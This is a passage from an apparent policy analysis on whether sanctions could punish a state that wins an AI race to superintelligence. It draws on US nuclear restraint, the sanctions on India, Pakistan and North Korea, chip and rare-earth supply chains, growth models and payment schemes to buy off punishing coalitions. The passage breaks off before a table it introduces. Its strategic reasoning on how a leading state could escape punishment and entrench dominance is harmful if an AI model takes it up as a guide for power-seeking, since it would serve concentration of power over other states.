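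The United States had few atomic bombs and built them slowly, which is enough to explain why it did not dominate the world before about 1948. But the shortage was partly a political choice. Washington cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, and President Truman apparently did not learn how few bombs existed until April 1947. A government determined to exploit its monopoly would have asked sooner and built bombs faster. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman supplied the city by air. That summer he told advisers that the atomic bomb was not a military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people.

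Later cases are better evidence of restraint, because by then the United States had many more weapons. According to a record published in The American Prospect (1994), Kennedy was briefed in 1961 on a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, for which the United States would probably have enough missiles by December 1963. He asked how long citizens would have to stay in shelters, but the attack never took place. Glaser and Fetter report that until recently the United States could also have destroyed the vast majority of China's strategic nuclear force, and it never tried. In both cases some retaliation was likely, against American allies if not the United States itself, so fear of retaliation may explain the restraint as much as principle does.

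An AI leader might escape some of the limits that Truman faced. It could copy its best systems in hours, although it would still have to build interceptors and drones in factories. But it might misjudge how long its lead would last. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested their first one the following month.

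## What happened to sanctions after India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons

Most states could not threaten a country that had gained a decisive AI advantage with nuclear retaliation, so economic sanctions would be their harshest punishment. The closest precedent is how countries were treated after testing nuclear weapons. A country that has exploded a nuclear device knows how to build another, and sanctions cannot take that knowledge away. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested despite warnings. The United States waived most of its economic sanctions on India within seven months, but UN sanctions on North Korea are still in force after twenty years.

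### India and Pakistan

The American law that applied to India and Pakistan was the Glenn Amendment of 1977. By 1998 it required the president to punish any country that set off a nuclear device, apart from the five that had done so before 1967. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions*, the president had to end most aid, arms sales and government export credits, oppose loans from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), stop American banks from lending to the country's government, and restrict exports of sensitive technology. The president could delay the sanctions for 30 days but could not cancel them alone, and the law contained no procedure for ending them.

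Congress had deliberately restricted the president's discretion over sanctions. *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere, 1999) quotes Glenn's senior aide, Leonard Weiss, on a 1981 version of the law. Ronald Reagan wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan, and legislators worried that he would overlook a Pakistani test, so they gave him no power to waive the sanctions. Withholding that power was close to the binding commitment that Schelling and Ellsberg recommend.

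India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions on 13 May. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May, and Clinton imposed the same sanctions on 30 May. Fourteen countries suspended aid programmes, though only Japan's were large. The Group of Eight (G8) industrial powers agreed to postpone international loans to both countries, except those for basic human needs.

Congress began to loosen the American sanctions two months later.

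| Date | What changed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 1998 | Congress exempted government credit for food exports | Concern that the law had no exemption for farm goods |
| 1 December 1998 | Clinton waived the bans on export credits and bank loans for a year, and stopped opposing IMF-linked loans to Pakistan | Both countries' commitments about further tests |
| 27 October 1999 | Clinton renewed many of the waivers with no time limit, more of them for India than for Pakistan | Congress had authorised it, and had said that broad export controls did not fit American security interests |
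| 22 September 2001 | President Bush waived all the remaining nuclear sanctions, including those on arms and sensitive technology | Keeping them would not serve American national security |
| 6 September 2008 | Nuclear exporting countries exempted India from their trade rules | India's promises on inspections and testing |

The first exemption came quickly because the sanctions hurt American farmers. In May, outraged members of Congress had demanded immediate sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Confrontation and Retreat*. On 9 July the Senate voted 98 to 0 to let the government finance food exports again. The law took effect a day before bids were due on a Pakistani order for 365,000 tons of wheat.

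The commitments Clinton cited later that year were much weaker than what he had asked for. In June his administration had called on both countries to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests, stop producing material for bombs and refrain from deploying nuclear weapons. Neither had signed the treaty when the last nuclear sanctions ended in 2001. But under the 1999 law, the waivers would lapse for either country that tested again. By then the sanctions were mainly a threat against future tests, which both countries could still avoid.

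The attacks of 11 September 2001 affected the sanctions on Pakistan more than those on India. The Bush administration had already said in August that it was reviewing the sanctions, mainly to ease those on India. Joseph Biden, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote that there was a case for helping Pakistan too, but only after the United States had resolved its concerns about Chinese missile technology. A month later the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, and Bush lifted the nuclear sanctions on both countries at the same time. Some restrictions on Pakistan remained because of its 1999 military coup and its missile programme.

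India eventually gained access to nuclear trade as well as relief from sanctions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, had formed in response to India's first nuclear test in 1974. Its rules barred most nuclear trade with states that did not open all their nuclear sites to international inspectors. In 2008, after three years of American diplomacy, the group exempted India, which kept its weapons but promised to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, let inspectors into the civilian ones and continue its halt to testing. The United States sought the exemption partly because it wanted a strong partner in Asia as China's power grew. Still, American restrictions on nuclear trade with India had lasted about thirty years, much longer than the Glenn sanctions, perhaps because they hurt fewer exporters.

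### What the 1998 sanctions cost

Estimates of the damage to India vary, but all are small. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) used a trade model to estimate that reimposing the Glenn sanctions would cost India $320 million, Pakistan $57 million and the United States $161 million. India's government put the country's loss in 1998 at about $1.5 billion, less than half a percent of its economy.

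Morrow and Carriere looked at capital flows as well as trade. Between April and June 1998, net capital inflows to India were $4.2 billion lower than in the same months of 1997, a drop of about 1 percent of the economy. Investors clearly cared about the sanctions, since share prices fell when Washington announced the details and rose when the Senate voted to relax them. But Morrow and Carriere think the Indian government's economic policies discouraged investors more. India then raised over $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad.

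Pakistan was more vulnerable because it was waiting for $1.2 billion of an IMF loan, which the United States and its partners blocked. Its foreign exchange reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November, enough to pay for about a month of imports. The government cut its growth forecast from 6 to 3.1 percent. The Trade Commission thought the effect on Pakistan was probably small, but it was trying to measure the effect of the American sanctions alone, and most of the harm came from the coalition's action at the IMF. Pakistan also hurt itself by freezing foreign currency accounts on the day of its first tests.

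Washington eased the pressure on Pakistan just as it was becoming severe. It had some reason to, since the financial collapse of a nuclear-armed country could have endangered everyone. A new capability can therefore partly protect its owner from punishment even if it does not let the owner defeat anyone.

The damage from sanctions depends as much on their duration as on their severity. A penalty of 1 percent of national income a year adds up to 10 percent of a year's income over a decade, but only half a percent if it ends after six months. Morrow and Carriere warned that easy waivers would weaken later threats because governments considering a nuclear test would expect the same leniency. They wanted Congress to keep the sanctions automatic and require a new law for each waiver. The proposal's weakness is that Congress had readily passed such laws in 1998.

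### North Korea

The UN Security Council increased its sanctions on North Korea over eleven years. Resolution 1718 followed the country's first nuclear test in October 2006 and banned trade in major weapons, nuclear and missile technology, and luxury goods. After the second and third tests, resolutions in 2009 and 2013 widened the arms ban and added cargo inspections and financial restrictions. Ordinary trade kept growing, and North Korea's foreign trade rose from about $3.0 billion in 2006 to $7.6 billion in 2014, according to South Korean figures that leave out trade between the two Koreas.

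The Council extended sanctions to the wider economy in 2016 and 2017, after three more nuclear tests and several launches of long-range missiles. Resolutions 2270 and 2321 restricted exports of coal and other minerals. In August 2017 Resolution 2371 banned exports of coal, iron and seafood. The next month Resolution 2375 banned textile exports and capped imports of refined oil. In December Resolution 2397 lowered the cap to 500,000 barrels a year and required states to send North Korean workers home within two years.

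These measures seriously damaged North Korea's economy. KOTRA, South Korea's trade promotion agency, estimated that exports fell by 86 percent in 2018, to $243 million, and that total trade fell by half, to $2.8 billion. South Korea's central bank estimated that the economy shrank by about 4 percent that year. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un asked President Trump to lift the main economic sanctions in return for dismantling the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Trump refused, and Kim kept his weapons.

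In 2020 North Korea closed its borders because of Covid-19, and its trade fell by another 73 percent, to less than $0.9 billion. This was a larger percentage fall than in 2018. Trade sanctions seem unlikely to coerce a government that was willing to do this to its own economy.

Russia voted for all the UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea through 2017. In May 2022, three months after invading Ukraine, it joined China in vetoing new ones. On 28 March 2024, it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that had investigated violations since 2009. Thirteen Council members voted to renew the panel, and China abstained. *Russia's Veto*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the 2024 veto as arguably the third step in an effort to undermine the sanctions.

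Russia's representative said the sanctions had not achieved their aims and were out of touch with reality, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The American representative replied that the expert panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations. Several governments accused Russia of buying North Korean missiles and ammunition for the war in Ukraine. South Korea's representative compared Russia's veto of the panel's renewal to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

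The veto ended the UN's independent monitoring, but the sanctions stayed in force. In October 2024 eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) covers North Korean labourers in Russia, Africa, China and other parts of Asia, more than six years after the UN deadline for sending them home. The team warned 35 countries before publishing it. The North Korean economy has recovered, partly through trade with Russia. South Korea's central bank estimated that it grew 3.7 percent in 2024, its fastest growth in eight years.

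Neither North Korea nor those sanctioning it had changed position by the end of 2026. In late October, eleven countries and the European Union reaffirmed that they would monitor the sanctions (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026). A North Korean spokesperson replied that pressure would not affect the country's position as a nuclear weapons state. In November, the UN committee amended its sanctions list again (notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions, *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List*, 2026). The same month, the European Union created an office to coordinate its sanctions on Russia and North Korea (Sokolin, *EU establishes new sanctions office targeting Russia, North Korea*, 2026).

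### Why the punishments weakened

Four causes help to explain why the sanctions weakened, and they did not apply equally to the three countries.

| Cause | India | Pakistan | North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions could not undo the capability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Punishers' exporters lost business | Strongly | Mainly wheat farmers | Hardly, in the United States |
| The punished state became useful | As a partner in Asia | For the war in Afghanistan | As an arms supplier to Russia |
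| Great powers fell out | No | No | Yes |

The first cause cannot explain much by itself. All three countries knew how to build nuclear weapons, but the sanctions on North Korea grew for eleven years while those on India shrank. Still, once a country looks unlikely to give up its weapons, the governments punishing it have one less reason to accept losses of their own. They may still want to discourage other countries, slow the growth of the arsenal or keep something to bargain with. American officials said they were punishing India to discourage other countries, but that aim did not outweigh the complaints of American exporters for long.

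Those complaints had some basis. The Trade Commission estimated that the United States would lose about 43 cents for every dollar of harm it did to India and Pakistan. The sanctions stopped official credit, which immediately put about $500 million of American exports to India at risk. They also delayed a $2.5 billion power plant in which the energy company Enron was a partner. Companies told the Commission that foreign customers had begun to see them as unreliable. The Commission expected suppliers in Japan, Europe and elsewhere in Asia to take the lost business.

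American exporters also had reason to feel that they were suffering alone. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) notes that no other country copied the American controls on technology with both civilian and military uses. It also reports that American exports to India fell only from $3.6 billion in 1997 to $3.5 billion in 1998 and were growing again in 1999. A small total loss can still produce strong pressure if a few industries bear most of it. The United States sold almost nothing to North Korea, so sanctions there did not create a similar lobby.

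Pakistan is the clearest example of a punished state becoming useful to the country punishing it. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States tolerated Pakistan's nuclear programme because it needed help against Soviet forces. In 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal was complete, it resumed punishment by cutting off aid under a different law. In 2001 it needed Pakistan again. American policy changed with the need for Pakistan's help, even though Pakistan's nuclear programme kept advancing.

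Great-power rivalry weakened the sanctions on North Korea, but not those on India and Pakistan. In 1998 Russia and the Western powers in the G8 agreed to hold back loans to India and Pakistan, and the United States later led the easing of sanctions on both countries. In 2024 most of the UN Security Council still wanted to enforce the sanctions on North Korea, but Russia had more to gain from North Korean weapons than from keeping the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

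The rules for ending a punishment also mattered. Congress could relax the Glenn Amendment by passing another law, so the farm lobby needed to persuade only American politicians. The UN sanctions have no end date, and lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Russia could end the expert panel because the panel's mandate needed regular renewal. Russia could ignore the sanctions, but it could not end them this way.

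### The states that never tested

The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that cases like these make sanctions look less effective than they are. Leaders who expect painful sanctions may never start a nuclear weapons programme, and their restraint attracts little attention. The governments that go ahead are mostly those that expect to withstand the sanctions. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) supports this argument with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000, a dataset of American sanctions, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

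Suppose twenty states want nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other five start programmes, and sanctions stop one of them. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of 20 percent, although threats and sanctions together stopped sixteen of the twenty states.

Miller's count of real cases shows a similarly low success rate for imposed sanctions. Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing Miller's later book in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), reports that sanctions against programmes already under way succeeded in only three of 22 cases. But the kind of country that seeks nuclear weapons has changed. Miller points out in an extract in The Dish's *Our War Against Nuclear War* (2014) that earlier seekers included American friends such as South Korea, Taiwan, Israel and France. After Congress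 made sanctions more automatic in the 1970s, new programmes came from states outside American influence, such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that the United States has not had to sanction a partner government for seeking nuclear weapons since 1998.

India's history also partly supports Miller. Morrow and Carriere cite a former Indian president, Ramaswamy Venkataraman, who said that international pressure had led India to shelve tests in 1983 and 1995. If he was right, the threat of punishment may have delayed India's second round of tests by fifteen years, although it did not prevent them.

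It is hard to tell how much of the restraint came from American sanctions. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group began restricting exports around the same time. Fuhrmann suggests that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may explain part of the change, though Miller found a similar pattern after accounting for membership. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects Soviet cooperation but finds the case for sanctions convincing. On balance, that case is strong enough that the failures in 1998 and 2006 should not count as proof that threats of sanctions are useless.

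Miller's argument is weaker evidence that punishment works after a state has obtained a forbidden capability. South Korea and Taiwan gave in to American pressure before either had built a bomb, when there was still a programme to stop. Both had begun their programmes before Congress passed the sanctions laws of the 1970s, so the sanctions came as a surprise. States that foresee sanctions and go ahead anyway are harder to dissuade.

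Miller has also warned that sanctions deter only if a state can avoid them by holding back. His 2019 CNAS paper, *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, gives examples of the United States failing to reward restraint. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that overthrew its government. In 2018 the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran although Iran was complying with its nuclear agreement. India, by contrast, kept its bombs and gained an exemption from nuclear trade rules. A government comparing these cases might reasonably conclude that finishing the weapon is safer than giving it up.

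### What carries over to a bid for superintelligence

None of the three countries gained dominance over its punishers. The United States could have kept blocking loans to Pakistan and withholding technology from India, but it chose to stop. The South Asian cases are therefore evidence that punishers can lose the motive to punish. They offer almost no evidence on whether an AI leader could destroy or block the means of punishment, but they suggest that it may not need to, because some punishers will give up when the only pressure on them comes from their own exporters. North Korea was also protected by its nuclear arsenal and by its neighbour China, which did not want it to collapse.

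Governments might be more determined to punish a state that wins in AI than they were to punish nuclear tests. India's tests broke a rule that Washington cared about, but they did not threaten American independence. A decisive AI advantage would threaten every other state, and governments may accept far larger losses to avoid subjugation than to defend a rule. But resisting the winner would be more dangerous than refusing to sell wheat, and a state that believed it could not reverse the outcome might prefer to seek a settlement early.

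An automatic punishment would be harder to design for AI. The Glenn Amendment defined its trigger precisely, as an instantaneous release of nuclear energy greater than the energy of one pound of TNT. Seismometers can detect a test thousands of times larger than that, and India announced its own tests in 1998. A law against attempts to build superintelligence would need an equally clear definition of a system or a lead that was too dangerous. Without one, a government that wanted to avoid the cost of sanctions could say that its rival had not triggered them.

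The successes Miller identifies are also a poor guide to how sanctions would affect the states most likely to build superintelligence. The threat of American sanctions works best on states that rely on the United States for trade and protection, but the leading contenders for superintelligence are the United States and China. Both may need foreign suppliers, but neither depends on another country for its security. Both can also veto Security Council resolutions, so the Council could never impose sanctions on either of them like those it has kept on North Korea for twenty years.

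## Whether sanctions could hurt the leading AI state

The United States could have kept hurting India and Pakistan with sanctions, but sanctions might do no harm to a state that had won the race to superintelligence, because it could learn to make whatever its rivals refused to sell.

### What a sanction needs

An embargo hurts if the target cannot replace the lost goods, the embargoing states control nearly all of the supply, and they maintain the embargo until the target's stocks run out. Suppose a state has a year's stock of an essential part and needs four years to build a factory that makes it. An embargo would then cause three years of shortages. If AI halved the construction time, the shortages would shrink by two-thirds, to one year. A second year's stock would prevent the remaining shortages.

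### What the United States and China depend on

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China's technology supply chains with those of the United States and its partners. The United States and China both have serious gaps, but in different places.

| | If the United States won | If China won |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Relies on TSMC in Taiwan for processors; two South Korean companies make about 85% of high-bandwidth memory | Has less than a tenth of TSMC's advanced capacity |
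| Chipmaking machines | Needs Dutch and Japanese suppliers | Foreign companies hold about three-quarters of the Chinese market |
| Minerals and magnets | China refines 91% of magnet rare earths and makes 94% of permanent magnets | Largely self-sufficient in refining |
| Energy equipment | Long waits for transformers and gas turbines | Ample electricity for data centres |
| Export markets | Sells mostly software and cloud services | Needs foreign buyers for its factories |

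The rare-earth shares are 2024 figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA). China is also the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals the IEA examined, with an average share of 70 percent.

The United States depends on allies for chips. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could do great damage by refusing to supply it, but most of them also rely on American protection, so they would be reluctant to refuse. China is more likely to punish the United States, and it could restrict minerals without help from other countries. Even minerals supplied in tiny amounts can matter. China controls about 79 percent of germanium production, and makers of fibre-optic cable need germanium for the glass cores. Goujon and colleagues note that a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more fibre than a conventional server rack.

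If China won, its rivals would have less left to threaten it with, because they are already using much of their leverage. The United States has banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, and has restricted exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines. China would have reached superintelligence first despite these controls, so threatening to keep them would add no pressure. The main threat left would be to stop servicing the foreign chipmaking machines that Chinese factories already own. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in August 2026, would press the Netherlands and Japan to do this. Without spare parts, the machines would degrade and eventually fail, though probably not quickly.

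That leverage is also shrinking. From mid-2024 to early 2026, sales in China fell about 3 percent a year for the five leading foreign toolmakers and grew 36 percent a year for the five leading Chinese ones. Goujon and colleagues think China is the only country with a credible path to making nearly the whole range of AI technology by itself.

Energy is a weakness only for the United States. By 2030 China should have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice the American figure. Chinese AI chips use about 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing, which reduces the effective figure to about 110 gigawatts. That would still be enough to match American computing power if China could make the chips.

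Investors could also refuse to lend to the winner, but this is probably the weakest form of pressure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that a $100,000 robot could return 200 percent a year and pay for itself in under six months. Governments would struggle to keep investors away from such returns, and the winner could also reinvest its own profits.

Closing export markets would hurt China badly today, because its factories make far more than its own people buy. It would hurt an automated economy less, because that economy could use its spare output to build more factories and would need foreign customers mainly to pay for imports.

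### China's rare-earth controls

In April 2025 China responded to American tariffs by requiring licences to export certain rare earths. The restrictions soon disrupted manufacturers abroad, and by June the two governments had reached a deal to ease exports (Modern Diplomacy, *China’s Rare Earth Magnet Exports Drop, Reviving Fears of Trade Leverage*, 2025).

In October China announced rules that went much further. According to Global Trade Alert, foreign companies would have needed Chinese approval to export magnets in which Chinese heavy rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. The Carnegie Endowment points out that case-by-case licensing let officials delay or refuse shipments without declaring an embargo. The United States threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. About a month after the announcement, following a summit in South Korea, China suspended the rules for a year,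 and the United States put off a plan to extend its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies.

The first deal took about two months and the second took one. That is much faster than sanctions usually work, probably because one government controlled the supply and its customers had no quick replacement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told SupplyChainBrain that he did not think the United States had ever before agreed to roll back its own controls in this way.

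However, China won only a modest concession, because the United States postponed one rule but kept its main controls on advanced chips. A government that will delay a blacklist to keep its car factories running might still accept far worse shortages for a decisive advantage. The threat of a 100 percent tariff may also help explain why China suspended its own rules so soon.

The pressure continued after the truce. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April. In 2026 the IEA reported that gallium and two heavy rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. China has since extended the suspension of its October rules to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export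 restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that China separately extended its suspension of curbs on minerals such as gallium and germanium to 27 January.

China's customers have been slow to find other suppliers. China cut off rare earths to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, and after 15 years of trying to diversify, Japan still bought 60 percent of its rare-earth imports from China, Quartz reported. Refining outside China is growing from a low base, but worldwide investment in critical minerals fell by 9 percent in 2025, according to BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026). A state that had won the AI race would have AI to help it replace suppliers faster than these customers have.

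### How a winner might do without imports

AI could help first with research, for instance by designing magnets that need no dysprosium or chips that older machines can make. It could then run the factories that replace imports. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers how far this could go. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assumes that AI and robots eventually do both mental and physical work. Output can then buy more labour, which produces more output, so growth keeps speeding up. In its simplest model, an economy's output at time *t* is

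Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its starting output and *k* is the same for every economy. Larger economies grow faster. Suppose two blocs that don't trade with each other start with 60 and 40 percent of world output. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown 2.5 times, and the larger bloc's share has risen to 86 percent. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 percent.

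A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else if the others keep trading. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. But Britain's rise took generations, and American growth would have to outpace the spread of AI to other countries.

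Forethought considers the objection that no country is self-sufficient. In its hypothetical case, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader keeps its share of world output and can still outgrow the rest. Output also soon recovers if it is doubling every year or even every week. Forethought thinks the leader would more plausibly reduce its trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

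The result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone suffers equally. If a leader with 60 percent of world output lost two-thirds of it, while the rest of the world lost only one-third, the leader's share would fall to 43 percent. In the same model, the rest of the world would then outgrow the leader, provided it had comparable AI and stayed united. An embargo on a few goods that only the leader lacked could have this unequal effect. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the world, unless it faced a very strong trade embargo.

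*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, using official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017. If robots replaced all human labour and the economy reinvested everything it made, output could double in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If output doubled every year, a two-year head start would mean four times the production.

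Binder does not consider an embargo, and part of the argument looks weaker if there is one. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so Binder expects even large increases in its cost to do little to slow growth. That is reasonable if the winner can get the minerals by paying more. But if nobody will sell them, their small share of spending does not protect the winner, as the germanium example shows.

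Other states might also need the winner's AI more than the winner needed their goods. The United States held about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Goujon and colleagues. A government whose banks and hospitals ran on American AI would hesitate to join an embargo against the United States. *The twilight of tech unilateralism* suggests that American technology controls rested on a related bet that, if the United States reached self-improving AI first, any leverage it lost over China in the process would hardly matter.

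But buyers can protect themselves from being cut off. Goujon and colleagues report that when Anthropic abruptly shut off its Fable 5 model in 2026, the backlash increased interest in open-weight models, which customers can run on their own machines and nobody can switch off. Selling AI abroad may also make the leading state more dependent on other countries. Forethought expects American AI systems to direct workers in German factories, for example, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If so, much of the new industry would grow in countries that could later withhold its products.

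### The years between software and factories

A lead in software could grow within months, but the leading state would still have to build for itself most of what it now imports. The figures below come from the IEA (as cited by Goujon and colleagues), Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), and Binder.

| What a winner might have to build | Time needed |
|---|---|
| A rare-earth mine outside China | About 8 years on average |
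| A chip factory | 2.5 to 6.5 years |
| A data centre | 1.25 to 5.5 years |
| Twice today's electricity supply, with AI and robots helping | About 4 years |

Apart from the electricity forecast, these times are for projects that people plan and build. AI could shorten them through better designs and round-the-clock work, and a government could waive permits to save more time. But halving the time for a mine would still leave four years. Binder expects total production to take several years to double at first, even with human-level AI, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them.

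Sanctions would matter most after the winner gains its software lead and before it becomes industrially independent. It would already look dangerous enough to unite other states against it, but it would still need their goods. On these figures, this period could plausibly last from two to eight years, or half that if AI made construction twice as fast. It would probably be shorter for China than for the United States in everything except chips, because China already has the refineries, power and factories. *When will AI transform the physical world?* (Davidson and MacAskill) discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

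Sytsma's model gives some idea of what sanctions could achieve in that period. It follows two blocs for 20 years and looks at runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's. Once the gap is fivefold, the follower restricts the leader's access to computing power and supplies until the end of the run. In runs where AI strongly accelerates its own improvement, medium restrictions prevent the hundredfold gap only 6 percent of the time, and strong ones 12 percent. In the other runs, medium restrictions prevent it 68 percent of the time, and strong ones 93 percent.

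The higher figures rest on only about 80 runs, and the model assumes that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income can impose and maintain the restrictions. Acting earlier helps, and strong restrictions that begin well before the fivefold gap prevent the hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time, even when AI is improving itself. Sanctions may lose most of their effect if followers wait until the leader is obviously rich.

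A few years of shortages would probably not outweigh the benefits of permanent dominance. The delay could matter more, because rivals might catch up in AI while the leading state waited for mines and chip factories, and it might then never achieve dominance. Pimpale estimates that a leader would need two to five years to build defences against nuclear retaliation. That period would largely overlap with the shortages, and satellites, drones and interceptors also need chips and magnets.

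A bidder that foresaw this would stockpile minerals and build refineries at home before it had the lead. China could detect some of this preparation because it would be selling the minerals, and its licensing officials could refuse unusually large orders.

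## Paying other states not to punish

A state that wins the race to superintelligence may still need other countries' minerals for several years, and it may never be sure it could stop every missile. It could reduce both dangers by offering its rivals benefits in return for accepting its victory. Advanced AI might let it offer medicines nobody else can make, faster economic growth, or protection against cyberattacks and epidemics. It could also offer access to the AI itself. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes how a leading AI state could trade such benefits for diplomatic support, including support for keeping AI technology from a competitor.

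### How an offer can undo a threat

After a bid succeeds, a state that threatened punishment may already have little to gain from carrying it out, and the winner can weaken its incentive further by offering benefits in return for not punishing. Suppose imposing an embargo would leave a government 3 units worse off, and the winner offers it medicines and investment worth 10 units in return for normal trade. Imposing the embargo would then leave the government 13 units worse off than accepting the offer. The offer gives the government much less reason to impose the embargo, even though the embargo could still hurt the winner just as much.

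India went from sanctions to an exemption from nuclear trade rules in ten years, and it had far less to offer than a state with superintelligence would.

A threat that the winner can buy off still deters somewhat, because the bidder has to count the payment as a cost. If an embargo would cost the winner 100 but a payment of 10 would end it, a bidder who foresees this can treat the threatened embargo as a cost of 10.

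The winner would also choose the form of payment, and could offer access to AI that runs on its own computers. It could switch off that access later, whereas it couldn't easily take back money it had already paid. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could go back on its promises and leave recipients more dependent than before. A government that accepted such access in place of punishing might later be too dependent on it to risk punishing the winner.

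### Buying off a coalition

Most punishments require several states, which can make them cheaper to prevent. Suppose five states could punish the winner, and each would gain a net 5 if the punishment succeeded. If punishment requires all five, the winner can prevent it by paying one of them slightly more than 5. If any three are enough, the winner must pay three states, so that only two remain willing to act, for a total of slightly more than 15. If any one state could punish the winner alone, the winner must pay all five, for a total of slightly more than 25.

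In general, if there are *n* possible punishers, *k* of them must act together, and each would net *g*, the winner has to pay slightly more than

(n − k + 1)g

An embargo on a metal that five countries mine may fail if one of them keeps selling, so the winner may need to persuade only one. But one country can carry out nuclear retaliation without help, so the winner would have to satisfy every nuclear power that might fire. China's control of rare earths similarly lets it punish the winner without other countries' help.

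The example assumes that all five states gain equally from punishment and know how many of them are needed to carry it out. It also assumes that they deal with the winner separately, that the winner pays what it promises, and that a state that takes the money doesn't punish.

The price changes a great deal if the states can bargain with one another. If punishment requires all five states, the other four lose a total of 20 when one drops out. They could offer that state up to 20 to stay, on top of the 5 it would gain from the punishment, so the winner would have to pay it more than 25. The four could also threaten to punish it for leaving.

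States that do not trust one another might agree not to punish the winner in return for almost nothing. Suppose any three of five states can punish the winner successfully, and states that stay out would benefit from a successful punishment at least as much as those that take part. The winner promises each state slightly more than 5 if its refusal to take part decides the outcome, and 0.1 otherwise. Each state then does best to refuse, whatever the others do. When all five refuse, no single refusal decides the outcome, so the winner owes only 0.5 in total. This works only if the states believe the winner would pay the larger amount, even though it expects never to owe it.

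States would also demand more if they feared the winner. States that expected to lose their independence might each gain 50 from successful punishment instead of 5, so buying off three of them would cost more than 150. Payment works best on governments that dislike the new order but think they can live with it.

### Promising a share in advance

Before anyone has won, a leading state could promise to share its gains. Its rivals could still fire missiles or withhold minerals, but they would have less reason to. *Against racing to AGI* argues that preventive war is especially plausible when a state will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. Dennis and colleagues add that a state might do better to accept a credible promise of a share than to enter a risky race it could lose.

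Such a promise can also make threats of punishment more effective. In the earlier illustrative model, it took a threat of 83 to deter a government that had an even chance of success and, if it held back, an even chance of losing to its rival. That figure is for a case where losing is as bad as winning is good. If the rival's promise made losing only a fifth as bad, a threat of 61 would be enough.

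However, some kinds of sharing could intensify a race. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which giving AI technology to a lagging state narrows the gap, so the state enters a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing medicines is less likely to have this effect, but sharing money might, since a government could spend it on chips.

How large would the share have to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives an answer for Tan's model of the race, in which a larger guaranteed share S for the follower raises the trigger for deployment, I / ((1 − 2S)π). Deployment has a positive expected payoff for the leader only if AGI is worth more than

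(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

The table uses the earlier values: a development cost I of 1, a chance π of 0.5 that the AGI works as intended, and a disaster cost D of 100.

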